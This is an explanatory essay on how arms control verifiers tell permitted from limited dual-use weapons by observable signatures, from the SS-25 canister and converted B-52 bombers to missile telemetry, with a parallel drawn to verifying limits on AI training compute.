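# Telling Dual-Use Systems Apart by Observable Signatures: Missiles, Bombers and AI Training Compute

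## What verifiers need to tell apart

Parties to an arms control treaty need to check each other's compliance, which is hardest when a permitted system looks almost the same as a limited one. Many missiles, aircraft and launchers are dual-use delivery systems, which can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Some nuclear missiles that a treaty bans also closely resemble ones it allows. To tell such systems apart, inspectors depend on signatures, which are measurable features of an object or activity, such as its shape, heat, flight path or radiation. Proposals to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models raise a similar problem, because the same chips in the same building can either train a model or run one.

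The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Verifiers had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled on trucks and launched from them, and the Soviet Union planned to turn some of its SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American negotiators objected that the sealed canister of an SS-25 might conceal an SS-20. The Moscow Times (2012) notes that one plant, at Votkinsk, had made both missiles, and that the SS-25 was slightly larger, so an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25. The negotiators could name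 only one distinguishing characteristic, the number of warheads, and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors check it by measuring neutrons outside the canister.

### Type, capability and loading

The canister dispute was about a missile's type. Treaties also raise questions about capability (whether an object could carry a nuclear weapon) and loading (whether it is carrying any now, and how many). People often confuse these three questions, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

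Type is a lasting property, so a party can demonstrate it once and the other side can use the result for years. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, relied on this. Each party had to hold exhibitions showing the distinguishing features of any new type, and launch canisters for different types of missile had to be distinguishable from each other.

Capability is harder to establish, because it includes what the owner could do with spare parts and a few weeks of work. To meet New START's limits, the United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry conventional weapons only. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) cites an Air Force estimate that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 of them would cost some $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 an aircraft. That would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. Pavel Podvig, an analyst who writes the blog Russian Strategic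 Nuclear Forces (2018), understands the physical difference to be largely a socket that connects a weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft, and he adds that the absence of the equipment itself is harder to verify. Satellites cannot see a difference like this, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 used functionally related observable differences, which are visible design features showing that an aircraft cannot perform the limited mission. The Air Force planned a weaker measure for the B-52s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the conventional-only aircraft would be outwardly identifiable, to help Russia monitor them. Such a mark shows what the owner has declared about the wiring, but the wiring itself would still need to be checked.

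What a missile or bomber carries can change overnight, and observers usually have to inspect it to find out. The literature uses the term warhead ambiguity for uncertainty about whether a delivery system carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Counting nuclear warheads is difficult in the same way. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, concluded that once a missile is in its launcher, there is no sure way to count its warheads without physical inspection. SALT II avoided this problem by counting each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. The count therefore depended on the missile's capability rather than its actual loading, and capability could be observed remotely because radar can detect warheads separating in a flight test. However, the rule could overcount. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile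 with seven warheads and said that it deployed the missile with three. By Lowenthal's figures, 550 of these missiles carried 1,650 warheads but would have counted as carrying 3,850.

New START instead let inspectors count the warheads actually on board missiles. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, however, neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would find none on board; the parties agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. An empty bomb bay is excellent evidence of a bomber's loading that day but almost no evidence of its capability.

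Under the SS-25 agreement, inspectors inferred which of two missile types was in a canister from the number of warheads it carried, rather than inferring the number of warheads from the type. This worked only because the Soviet Union deployed the two types with different numbers of warheads.

### Monitoring and verification

Lowenthal defines monitoring as gathering data, and verification as assessing the data and deciding how much they matter and what to do about them. Better monitoring cannot settle a verification dispute when the two sides disagree about what the treaty requires, as the United States and Russia did under New START. The United States removed 56 missile tubes on its Trident submarines from the treaty count by taking out the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the tube covers shut. Russia replied that it could not confirm that the tubes were incapable of launching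 missiles. According to Podvig in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the two sides did not disagree about the hardware, and the United States did not deny that it could reverse the change. It argued that the treaty did not require irreversibility and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point, but softened his view after a reader pointed him to a passage in the treaty's protocol that allowed a choice of conversion procedures.

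Verifiers' judgements are also a matter of degree. Lowenthal reports that specialists grade their confidence from high to very low and ask whether verification is adequate. They avoid the word "verifiability" because it implies a certainty that nobody can attain. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman call verification adequate when the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. That standard tolerates some small-scale cheating, but it tightens as arsenals shrink, because a hidden stock too small to matter among thousands of weapons could matter among hundreds.

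The data come from three kinds of source. One is national technical means, which are a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites and radars, used without entering the other state. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty provided for their use, forbade each party to interfere with the other's, and forbade deliberate concealment that would impede them. New START repeated all three provisions but exempted cover and concealment practices at bases for intercontinental missiles. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, judged that such sensors could count launchers and detect new silos and missile tests, but could not tell a missile with several warheads from a similar one with a single warhead. He also warned that a missile's outward size reveals little about its accuracy or the number of warheads it can carry.

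Cooperative measures make the other side's sensors more effective. Perry cites a report that the Soviet Union promised to display special handling equipment beside silos where it was installing multiple-warhead missiles, so that American satellites could photograph the equipment. Under New START, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, and every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier.

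On-site inspection, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's facilities under agreed procedures, can reveal what remote sensors miss. New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect one warhead, while the host kept them covered to hide their design. But inspection depends on the host's continued consent. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026. No successor is in sight. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks,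 according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). For now, the United States and Russia monitor each other's strategic forces mostly with their own sensors.

### When a signature is informative

An observation, whatever its source, is evidence about compliance only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a canister holds either a banned missile or a permitted one. The truck, the canister and the fence around the base would look the same in both cases, so even a perfect photograph of them would not help the verifier tell which missile is inside.

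Two numbers describe a test. The detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags. Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which measures how far the alarm should move the verifier's opinion:

odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

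A good test can still leave a verifier in doubt, as an invented example shows. If the prior probability of a violation is 10%, then 100 of 1,000 canisters hold the banned missile. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test flags 90 of those canisters and 90 of the 900 without the missile. Half of the 180 alarms are false, so the probability of a violation after an alarm is 50%. The formula gives the same answer because prior odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9, are even odds. If the signature were equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 10%.

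The probability that an alarm indicates a violation depends heavily on the prior, or base rate. If only 1% of canisters were in violation, an alarm from the same test would raise the probability to about 8%. In the original example, the test passes 820 canisters, of which 10 hold the banned missile, so a clean result also changes the probability, lowering it from 10% to about 1.2%.

Detection rates can mislead when quoted without false-alarm rates. Milburn and Watman argued that a new Soviet missile would have to pass undetected through four stages, including testing and production, and that even with a 50% chance of detection at each stage, only 6% of such programmes would escape. This assumes that the stages are independent, but a state that hides its testing well is probably good at hiding production too. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If, for illustration, each stage had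 a false-alarm rate of 10%, a verifier who treated any single alarm as suspicious would catch 94% of violators and wrongly suspect 34% of compliant programmes. Checking all four stages instead of one would catch more violators, but an alarm would be weaker evidence of a violation, because the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to less than 3.

### Signatures that an evader can choose

An evading state can change the detection rate, which the example treats as fixed, as it might be in a test for a disease. If the state learns which effect the inspectors measure and shields its banned missiles until the test flags only 10% of them, the same rate as for permitted missiles, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the result no longer helps inspectors tell the two apart. The state can also make its permitted missiles set off the alarm, so that alarms become routine. A detection rate measured on objects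 that nobody was trying to hide is thus an upper limit on the rate to expect when a state is cheating.

Perry thought evasion was tempting when the reward was large and both the chance of being caught and the penalty were small. He pointed out that the decision depends on how capable the evader believes the sensors are, which gives states a reason to keep their sensors' abilities secret. But a state that publicly accuses another of a violation may have to reveal how it knows. Perry also noted that an evader need not hide everything, since some events attract no attention because they look ordinary.

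The value of a signature therefore depends on how hard it is to fake or suppress. Paint is easy to change, while a full-range missile test is hard to disguise, though Perry doubted that a state would always need one before deploying a weapon. He saw no feasible way to verify a cruise missile's range by inspection, because 15 or 20 centimetres of extra fuselage for fuel could turn a 650-mile missile into one that flies 1,300 nautical miles. Verifiers can limit the evader's choices. At the former SS-20 bases, after measuring the canisters, American inspectors could pick one at random and have it opened in front of them.

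### The parallel question for AI

In the AI case, training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs without changing its parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a model class is a group of models that a rule treats alike, defined by training compute, capability or purpose. Training and inference can share the same AI chips, which are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), built for this arithmetic. A treaty that limited training but permitted inference would therefore raise something close to a loading question, because the activity can change within hours while the hardware stays the same. Verifiers would also need a running total, because training compute accumulates over the whole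 run and a single visit would show only what was happening at the time. Can measurements made from outside show that a data centre is training a model, how large the training run is, and what class of model will result, even when the operator wants to keep this secret?

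## Visible differences built into bombers and launchers

When a limited system and a permitted one look alike, negotiators can require the owner to modify one of them in a way that the other side's satellites or inspectors can see. Bombers are the usual candidates because one airframe can serve as a nuclear bomber, a conventional bomber, a tanker or a patrol aircraft. SALT II, START I (the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) and New START all used this method. Over time, the permitted aircraft became closer in function to the limited ones, and the differences became smaller and harder to see from outside.

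### The SALT II rule

SALT II capped each side's strategic delivery systems at 2,400, and at 2,250 from 1981, so the parties had to agree which aircraft counted as heavy bombers. The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists the existing types: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 (Bear) and Myasishchev (Bison). The list did not include the Soviet Backfire, whose range the two sides disputed. Any future type would count if it could perform a heavy bomber's mission about as well as these aircraft, or better. Any bomber type equipped for cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres would also count, whatever the aircraft's own range.

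Every aircraft of a listed type counted, whatever its owner said it was for, unless functionally related observable differences exempted it. The other side had to be able to verify these differences with its national technical means, although the owner could take cooperative measures to help.

The Soviet Union had 31 Bisons that it used as tankers. They counted as heavy bombers by default because they belonged to a listed type. The Soviet Union promised to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, which would have removed them from the count. The United States never ratified the treaty, so the six-month period never began. The parties agreed that the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft based on the Tupolev-95, was a different type in its current configuration, without requiring any visible difference.

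A heavy bomber also had to be classified by its weapons, because cruise missile carriers fell under a tighter ceiling. Each side could have a combined total of 1,320 cruise missile bombers and launchers for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, with at most 1,200 of them missile launchers. A side with 1,200 such launchers could therefore have 120 cruise missile bombers, and had to give up one launcher for each additional bomber.

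A B-52 that carried only bombs did not count towards this ceiling, so the Soviet Union needed to know which B-52s carried long-range cruise missiles. SALT II again required a functionally related difference for new types of aircraft, but for existing heavy bombers such as the B-52 it accepted any externally observable difference, even one unrelated to carrying missiles. The US Air Force gave its cruise missile B-52Gs curved fairings where the wings met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The fairings played no part in carrying or launching missiles, so an air force that wanted to cheat could have left them off its missile carriers.

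The parties defined a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could fly before running out of fuel. If one missile flew more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as having a range above 600 kilometres. A shorter-range type stayed outside the limit if its external design distinguished it from the longer-range types. Under SALT II, any launchers that a party built or substantially rebuilt for multiple-warhead missiles after the treaty took effect also had to look different from those for single-warhead missiles.

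### Why the difference has to affect function

Suppose a treaty required only a white stripe on each permitted bomber. A state that wanted to cheat would paint stripes on its banned bombers too, and the stripe would no longer distinguish them. If the treaty instead required removing the bomb bay, the state could not disguise a banned bomber this way without losing the capability it wanted to keep. To get it back, the state would have to rebuild the aircraft, which takes time and might attract attention.

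New START's rules for eliminating a bomber are the extreme case. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a US guide to the treaty for the Senate, explains that the owner had to cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two. The cut could not be at an assembly joint, where mechanics might rejoin the pieces. The owner then had to leave the pieces in view of satellites for 60 days.

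Paint can still be useful as a label. Under New START, a party could keep a mobile missile launcher's vehicle for other work after completing a full set of elimination procedures, which the other side could inspect. If the vehicle stayed at a declared facility, its paint scheme had to be distinguishable by satellite, which made it easier to track as a former launcher.

Most functional differences are harder to reverse than a painted stripe but easier to reverse than a severed wing. An owner can usually reverse them, so they give the other side warning time rather than permanent assurance. The amount of warning depends on how long the reversal takes and whether anyone can see it.

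### What photographs could not show

Even a well-designed rule for aircraft left gaps. During the American debate over ratifying SALT II, Bennett and Kupperman (1979) took opposite sides in *The Battle Over Verification* on whether the United States could verify the treaty. Charles Kupperman, a defence analyst with the Committee on the Present Danger, argued that no satellite photograph, however precise, could reveal a cruise missile's range or the type of warhead it carried. Satellites could not photograph anything inside a building or under canvas. The Soviet Union had also obtained the technical manual for the KH-11, reportedly the most advanced American photographic satellite, so it knew what the satellites could photograph on each pass. Kupperman thought that cruise missiles inside Backfire bombers would be virtually impossible to detect.

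Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists conceded that cruise missiles were hard to verify because they were small. But he thought the Soviet Union was too far behind in developing them to exceed the treaty's limits before it expired at the end of 1985. He also saw the cruise missile limits as part of a bargain in which the Soviet Union accepted limits on its land-based multiple-warhead missiles, which satellites and radar could check with confidence.

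Kupperman was right about photographs, and Bennett's reply did not show otherwise. But the warhead problem mattered less under SALT II, because the treaty's definition of a cruise missile covered both nuclear and conventional weapons, so a verifier did not need to identify the warhead. The range problem was more serious because some of the treaty's limits depended on the 600-kilometre line. As Perry had pointed out, a few extra centimetres of fuselage could hold enough fuel to change a missile's range greatly. Counting aircraft instead of missiles helped, because a bomber is much easier to see. But the verifier still had to know which bombers carried the long-range missiles, and for existing types this could depend on a mark. Bennett's argument about the Soviet lag would hold only until the Soviet Union caught up.

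### The B-1 under START I

START I also treated cruise missile bombers separately. It counted a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as carrying several of them, although fewer than it could actually carry (Pifer, 2010, *New START*). A bomber not equipped for them counted as carrying one warhead. The United States wanted its B-1s in the second group. They could still carry nuclear bombs, so the agreed features had to show only that they could not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

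The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004), a set of statements to the treaty's compliance commission, list these features:

- The aircraft had no large vertical blade antenna on top of the fuselage near the middle of the wing.
- Covers blocked five or seven attachment joints on each side of the fuselage, where mechanics could otherwise mount pylons for cruise missiles. One more joint on each side stayed open because ground crews also used it to jack up the aircraft.
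- The bulkhead between the forward and intermediate weapons bays was in its original position, and the bay doors were all 4.56 metres long. This left too little room to load a long-range nuclear cruise missile.

The bulkhead is the best of these signatures, because an inspector can measure the doors, and the measurements bear directly on whether the missile fits. The missing antenna is closer to an identifying mark. Under the agreement, the United States would attach the covers by a "process equivalent to welding", but the treaty did not define the phrase, and the replacement of covers on B-1s became an issue between the parties.

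In 2004 the United States described the process. Workers took the covers off, applied metal epoxy to the covers and the airframe, and pressed them together to form a strong bond. They then added rivets to the oblong covers and bolts to the circular ones, and painted over them. Inspectors would see only the covers, so they had to rely largely on the American account of what lay underneath, and therefore of how hard the covers would be to remove.

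To make up for this, the United States offered to open every B-1 at its bases to inspection, without counting this against the treaty's inspection quotas, and to brief inspectors on how it had replaced the covers. It promised advance notice of future modifications, except where flight safety made that impossible. It also said that if it ever restored the joints for nuclear cruise missiles, it would do so at a major bomber repair facility, which was useful to Russia because the aircraft would have to go to a known place for the work. The U.S. Department of Defense also said there were no plans to return the B-1 to a nuclear role, but an inspector looking at an aircraft cannot check that.

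### Distinguishability under New START

New START set a harder task than START I because it required a converted bomber to be incapable of using any nuclear weapon. Under START I, a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles could still carry nuclear bombs.

New START defined "distinguishable" more loosely than SALT II, which had no on-site inspections and required a functionally related difference that satellites could verify. Under New START, two items were distinguishable if their functional and external differences, taken together, set them apart to satellites or, where the inspecting party found the satellite evidence inconclusive, to inspectors on site. If the functional difference was inside the aircraft, the owner also had to provide an external difference, but did not have to make it visible from space or display the aircraft to satellites. New START's negotiators could accept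 smaller differences because inspectors could look for them up close. A party that remained dissatisfied could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for resolving questions.

The negotiators tried to distinguish nuclear from conventional weapons only for some systems. On ballistic missiles, they counted conventional warheads just like nuclear ones. Pifer notes that this spared both sides the far more intrusive inspections needed to tell the two apart, and it constrained the United States little because it expected to deploy few, if any, conventional warheads on such missiles. Treating all bombers alike would have constrained it more. The United States wanted to keep conventional bombers outside the limits, along with four Trident submarines that it had refitted for conventional cruise missiles, so it had to demonstrate that these bombers and submarines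 could no longer carry out their old nuclear missions.

The B-1B was the simpler case because the United States planned to convert the entire fleet. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, the United States had to hold an exhibition and record the features that distinguished a converted B-1B from a nuclear-equipped one. Once the whole fleet was converted, the B-1B would no longer be subject to the treaty's limits. Russia would keep the right to one inspection a year, at either Ellsworth or Dyess Air Force Base, where inspectors could choose up to three aircraft and check them for the recorded features. Because any nuclear-equipped B-1B would be a violation, inspectors would not have to sort nuclear B-1Bs from conventional ones at the same base.

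The Air Force kept both nuclear and conventional B-52Hs in service. New START generally banned basing nuclear and conventional heavy bombers together, but an agreed exception allowed it for aircraft of the same type, and the United States told Russia that it would use the exception for B-52Hs. An aircraft's home base would therefore be little help in identifying its version. Crews finished the first conversion at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in the summer of 2015, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*. The Air Force planned to convert 30 operational aircraft and 12 in storage in Arizona. Officials included the stored aircraft to spare them from destruction under the treaty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force eventually converted 41 aircraft, of which 30 are in the active fleet, 10 are in storage and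 one was lost in an accident, according to Scappatura and Tanter.

The conversion preserved the B-52H's full conventional capabilities, including its long range and its ability to deliver heavy weapons. The most specific public description comes from a weak source, Trud's *САЩ увеличават с 65% основния си флот от бомбардировачи с ядрено оръжие*, a Bulgarian newspaper article that relays a report by Military Watch Magazine. By this account, technicians removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons by code, along with its interconnection box, and fitted a plate to keep the switch from being reinstalled. They also removed cable connectors and sealed the cable bundles. Small fins were reportedly added to the converted aircraft to identify them from the outside.

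After converting a bomber, the Air Force had to keep it at a viewing site for up to 30 days so that Russia could inspect it. On later visits to a base with both converted and unconverted bombers, inspectors could choose up to two converted aircraft and check that they still could not use nuclear weapons. If Trud's description is accurate, the evidence consisted mostly of missing parts, a plate and some sealed cables.

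The converted launch tubes on Trident submarines were even harder to check from a distance, because each submarine kept working missile tubes alongside the disabled ones. The United States had to exhibit a converted tube and an unconverted one on the same type of submarine, and the converted tubes could be inspected for as long as the treaty was in force. It also had to exhibit separately each of the four submarines that carried conventional cruise missiles. Russia could then inspect these four up to six times in total, but no submarine more than twice.

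### The dispute over reversible conversions

On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia objected to 56 Trident tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and to all 41 converted B-52H bombers. The United States no longer counted these 97 delivery systems, which equalled about 12% of the 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers that each side could have.

For the tubes, Russia could cite a more convincing method in the treaty's protocol, which was to reduce a tube's height or diameter until it could no longer hold the smallest submarine missile the party deployed. An inspector could measure that change, and undoing it would mean rebuilding the tube. The United States had instead removed the gas generators and bolted the covers shut. For the bombers, Scappatura and Tanter think Russia's complaint concerned electronic equipment in the weapons bay. Inspectors could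 see that some parts were missing, but they had no agreed way to assess how the remaining equipment functioned, so they could not establish that it was unable to arm a nuclear weapon.

The treaty's text supports the American reply that conversions did not have to be irreversible. The protocol let each party choose its conversion procedure and gave inspectors repeated opportunities to confirm that the owner had not reversed a conversion. Those inspections would have made little sense if every conversion had to be permanent. The standard for elimination was stricter and required the owner to make the weapon inoperable.

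Russia's argument about confirmation was stronger. The protocol required procedures whose results the other party could confirm, and a demonstration that left the other party unconvinced did not obviously meet that requirement. But the protocol did not explicitly require a demonstration to convince the other party. If Russia questioned a new procedure, the parties had to discuss it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the United States could continue converting in the meantime.

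The American reply also relied on Russia being able to keep checking, but inspections stopped in 2020. After that, Russia could rely only on the physical changes, which American officials have described as easy to undo. Scappatura and Tanter quote Brian Knight of the Air Force's B-52 programme office, who called restoring nuclear capability "relatively easy", and Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, who described the conversions as a hedge against future uncertainty. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reports an Air Force estimate that also suggests the changes are easy to reverse. On balance, the United States had the stronger reading of the treaty, but Russia was right that the modifications would offer little protection once inspectors could no longer visit.

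Russia raised a smaller complaint about four American "training silos". New START required each party to count the full-scale silo launchers it used for training. The United States had reported these four as training launchers under START I, but it stopped reporting them, saying they were only replicas that could not launch a missile. The American reading is reasonable, since a silo that cannot launch anything is hardly a full-scale launcher. Inspectors could probably have settled the question with a visit, because a silo's ability to launch a missile depends on what is physically in it.

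### Aegis Ashore

Missile defence sites raised a similar problem, because a silo or tube that holds an interceptor might also hold an offensive missile. New START banned converting any more launchers of intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles into interceptor launchers. It exempted five silos at Vandenberg in California that the United States had already converted, but required an exhibition to show that they could no longer launch intercontinental missiles and to record their distinguishing features. Russia could request a second exhibition to check that the United States had not converted them back.

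No comparable procedure covered Aegis Ashore, the American missile defence system in Romania and Poland. Its launcher is a land-based relative of the Mark 41, the set of vertical tubes from which US Navy ships fire interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The INF Treaty exempted interceptors but banned ground launchers for cruise missiles with the Tomahawk's range. Russia argued that the sites violated the treaty because their tubes could fire Tomahawks. The United States answered that the land-based launcher was a different system, though it shared some structural components with the naval one. It said Aegis Ashore lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a cruise missile, and that nobody had tested it with one.

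Both claims could be true, because the sites might have been unable to fire Tomahawks as configured but able to do so with new equipment and software. Satellite images would show much the same tubes either way, and Russia could not send inspectors under the INF Treaty because its inspections had ended in 2001. Even a visit might not have settled the question, since software can change after inspectors leave. Engineered limits on AI clusters would have the same problem if they existed only in software.

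In August 2019, about two weeks after the INF Treaty ended, the United States launched a Tomahawk variant from a Mark 41 launcher on land in California. Russia took this as confirmation of its complaint, but the Pentagon said the test launcher was configured differently from Aegis Ashore's. The test made Russia's worry more plausible by showing that land-based Mark 41 tubes could fire cruise missiles with the right supporting equipment, though it did not show that the European sites had that equipment.

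In early 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites, in exchange for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Such visits could have shown what the tubes held on a given day, but they would not have resolved Russia's complaint that the tubes could hold Tomahawks. A physical change that kept a Tomahawk from fitting while leaving room for the interceptor would have been a stronger remedy, if engineers could have found one.

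### After New START expired

New START allowed only one five-year extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but told the New York Times the following January, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Scappatura and Tanter note that Putin's offer covered only the numerical limits, so inspectors would not have returned to check the converted bombers and tubes even if Washington had accepted it.

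The United States had prepared for the B-52Hs to regain their nuclear role. Under Section 1626 of a defence law that President Biden signed in December 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force may reconvert them once New START is no longer in force. If the administration uses this power, reconversion must start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry, by 7 March 2026, and finish by the end of 2029. Scappatura and Tanter call the reconversion "Congressionally-mandated" in their summary, but explain later in the essay that the law leaves the decision to the administration.

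General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in June 2025 that the command could add nuclear capacity to both bombers and land-based missiles if ordered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). After the treaty expired, the command repeated that it could restore nuclear capability to the entire B-52 fleet, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. On 3 March 2026 it launched an unarmed Minuteman III with two test re-entry vehicles, according to Air Force Materiel Command, although the deployed missiles carry one warhead each.

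In February 2026, the Bulgarian news report *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* (Dir.bg) said that the United States had made no official decision to expand its nuclear forces. No order to reconvert the B-52Hs appears to have become public since then.

Reconversion would also add less firepower than the extra aircraft could carry. Each B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 46 aircraft that kept their nuclear role could carry 920, and a full fleet of 76 could carry 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that only about 500 such missiles are assigned to the force, enough to fill 25 aircraft. Until the United States builds more missiles, 30 additional nuclear bombers would mainly let it spread its existing ones across more aircraft.

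Russia would have trouble detecting a reconversion if the United States did not announce it. The work Trud describes is mostly electrical, and the Air Force could do it without removing the external markings. Russia could still identify the 30 aircraft by their markings in satellite images, but could no longer rely on those markings to tell which bombers were conventional.

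## What flight tests reveal about range and payload

Photographs reveal little about a missile's range or payload, but other states can learn about both by watching its flight tests.

Radars record a missile's position repeatedly, so analysts can work out its speed, direction and landing point. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot exhaust, which shows where the missile took off and how long its engines burned. Antennas pick up telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test. Bernard explains in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (2016), a history published by the US National Security Agency, that no single kind of sensor could answer all of analysts' questions about Soviet missiles, including their fuel, lifting power, range and accuracy. Collecting this data also depended on geography. Many Soviet test ranges lay deep inland, but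 intercontinental missiles came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, within reach of an American listening station on Shemya Island in Alaska.

### From speed to range

A ballistic missile burns its engines for only a few minutes and then coasts. Where it lands therefore depends on its speed, direction and position at burnout, the moment the engines stop. The lowest burnout speed v that will carry it a given distance is

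v² = gR × 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius, and φ is the range angle, which is the distance flown divided by R. The formula leaves out the missile's height at burnout, air drag and the Earth's rotation, so analysts who need a precise answer simulate the whole flight.

SALT II defined an intercontinental missile as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. Dividing that distance by the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres gives a range angle of 0.863 radians, or about 49 degrees. The sine of half the angle is 0.418, so the fraction in the formula is 0.836 divided by 1.418, or 0.590. Multiplying by gR, which is 62.5 km²/s², gives v² = 36.9 km²/s² and a speed of about 6.1 kilometres per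 second. For a range of 10,000 kilometres, the fraction is 0.828 and the speed is about 7.2 kilometres per second.

The missile with 82% more range needs only about 18% more speed, so a small error in measured speed causes a large error in estimated range. A 1% error in speed changes the range estimate by about 170 kilometres for the shorter-range missile and about 450 kilometres for the longer-range one.

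The formula gives the speed for the most efficient path. A missile that climbs more steeply follows a lofted path, and lands closer to its launch site than it could have reached. The same simplified physics gives these figures:

| Path | Speed at burnout | Angle above the horizon | Peak height | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient path to 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | 33° | 1,000 km | 5,500 km |
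| Most efficient path to 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 23° | 1,300 km | 10,000 km |
| Lofted path | 7.2 km/s | 60° | 3,800 km | 5,500 km |

An observer who knew only the lofted missile's launch and impact points would estimate its range at 5,500 kilometres, but also tracking its speed or peak height would show that it could reach 10,000 kilometres. A state may loft a missile for innocent reasons, such as keeping a test inside its own territory.

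The distance a missile flies in a test is a lower limit on its range. Short flights therefore cannot prove that a missile is short-ranged, however many there are, though a single long flight can disprove it.

### Throw-weight and warheads from telemetry

Throw-weight is the mass a ballistic missile can deliver to a given range, including its warheads and the mechanism that releases them. Telemetry is the best outside evidence of it, but is hard for another country to collect and interpret. Brandwein explains in *Telemetry Analysis*, a CIA article that stayed secret until 1994, that American analysts could usually record a signal only while the missile was above the horizon of a listening post. They also had no key showing which channel carried which measurement, and no scale for converting the traces into physical units.

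They identified the channels with the help of physics. A missile under constant thrust accelerates faster and faster as it burns fuel and gets lighter, so its acceleration a, measured in multiples of g, follows the curve

a × (K₁ − t) = K₂

where t is the time since ignition, K₁ is the starting weight of the missile divided by the rate at which it burns propellant, and K₂ is its thrust divided by the same rate. A trace with this shape was probably acceleration. If small wobbles in another trace matched those in the acceleration, that trace was probably the pressure in the engine's thrust chamber.

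Brandwein gives an example of what analysts could learn from acceleration alone. A missile's first stage burns for 100 seconds, and after a five-second pause the second stage burns for 145. If the second stage had kept burning at the same rate, the acceleration curve would have reached infinity 58 seconds after burnout, when no mass was left. The mass remaining at burnout is therefore 58/145, or 40%, of the mass of propellant that the second stage burned. This remaining mass includes both the payload and the empty stage, so the payload can be at most 40% of the propellant mass.

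Analysts needed the missile's size to turn the ratio into tonnes. Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration, so analysts could work out the diameter from a slow wave in the fuel-level trace. The pipe that carries propellant past the lower tank vibrates like an organ pipe, and they used its pitch to work out that tank's length. Comparing how fast the fuel and oxidiser levels fell helped them identify the propellants.

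Suppose these methods show that the stage burned 10 tonnes of propellant, leaving 4 tonnes at burnout. If the analyst estimates that the empty stage weighs 2 tonnes, the payload estimate is also 2 tonnes. But if the empty stage actually weighs 2.5 tonnes, the payload is only 1.5 tonnes. Brandwein warned that an early mistake would carry through to later results.

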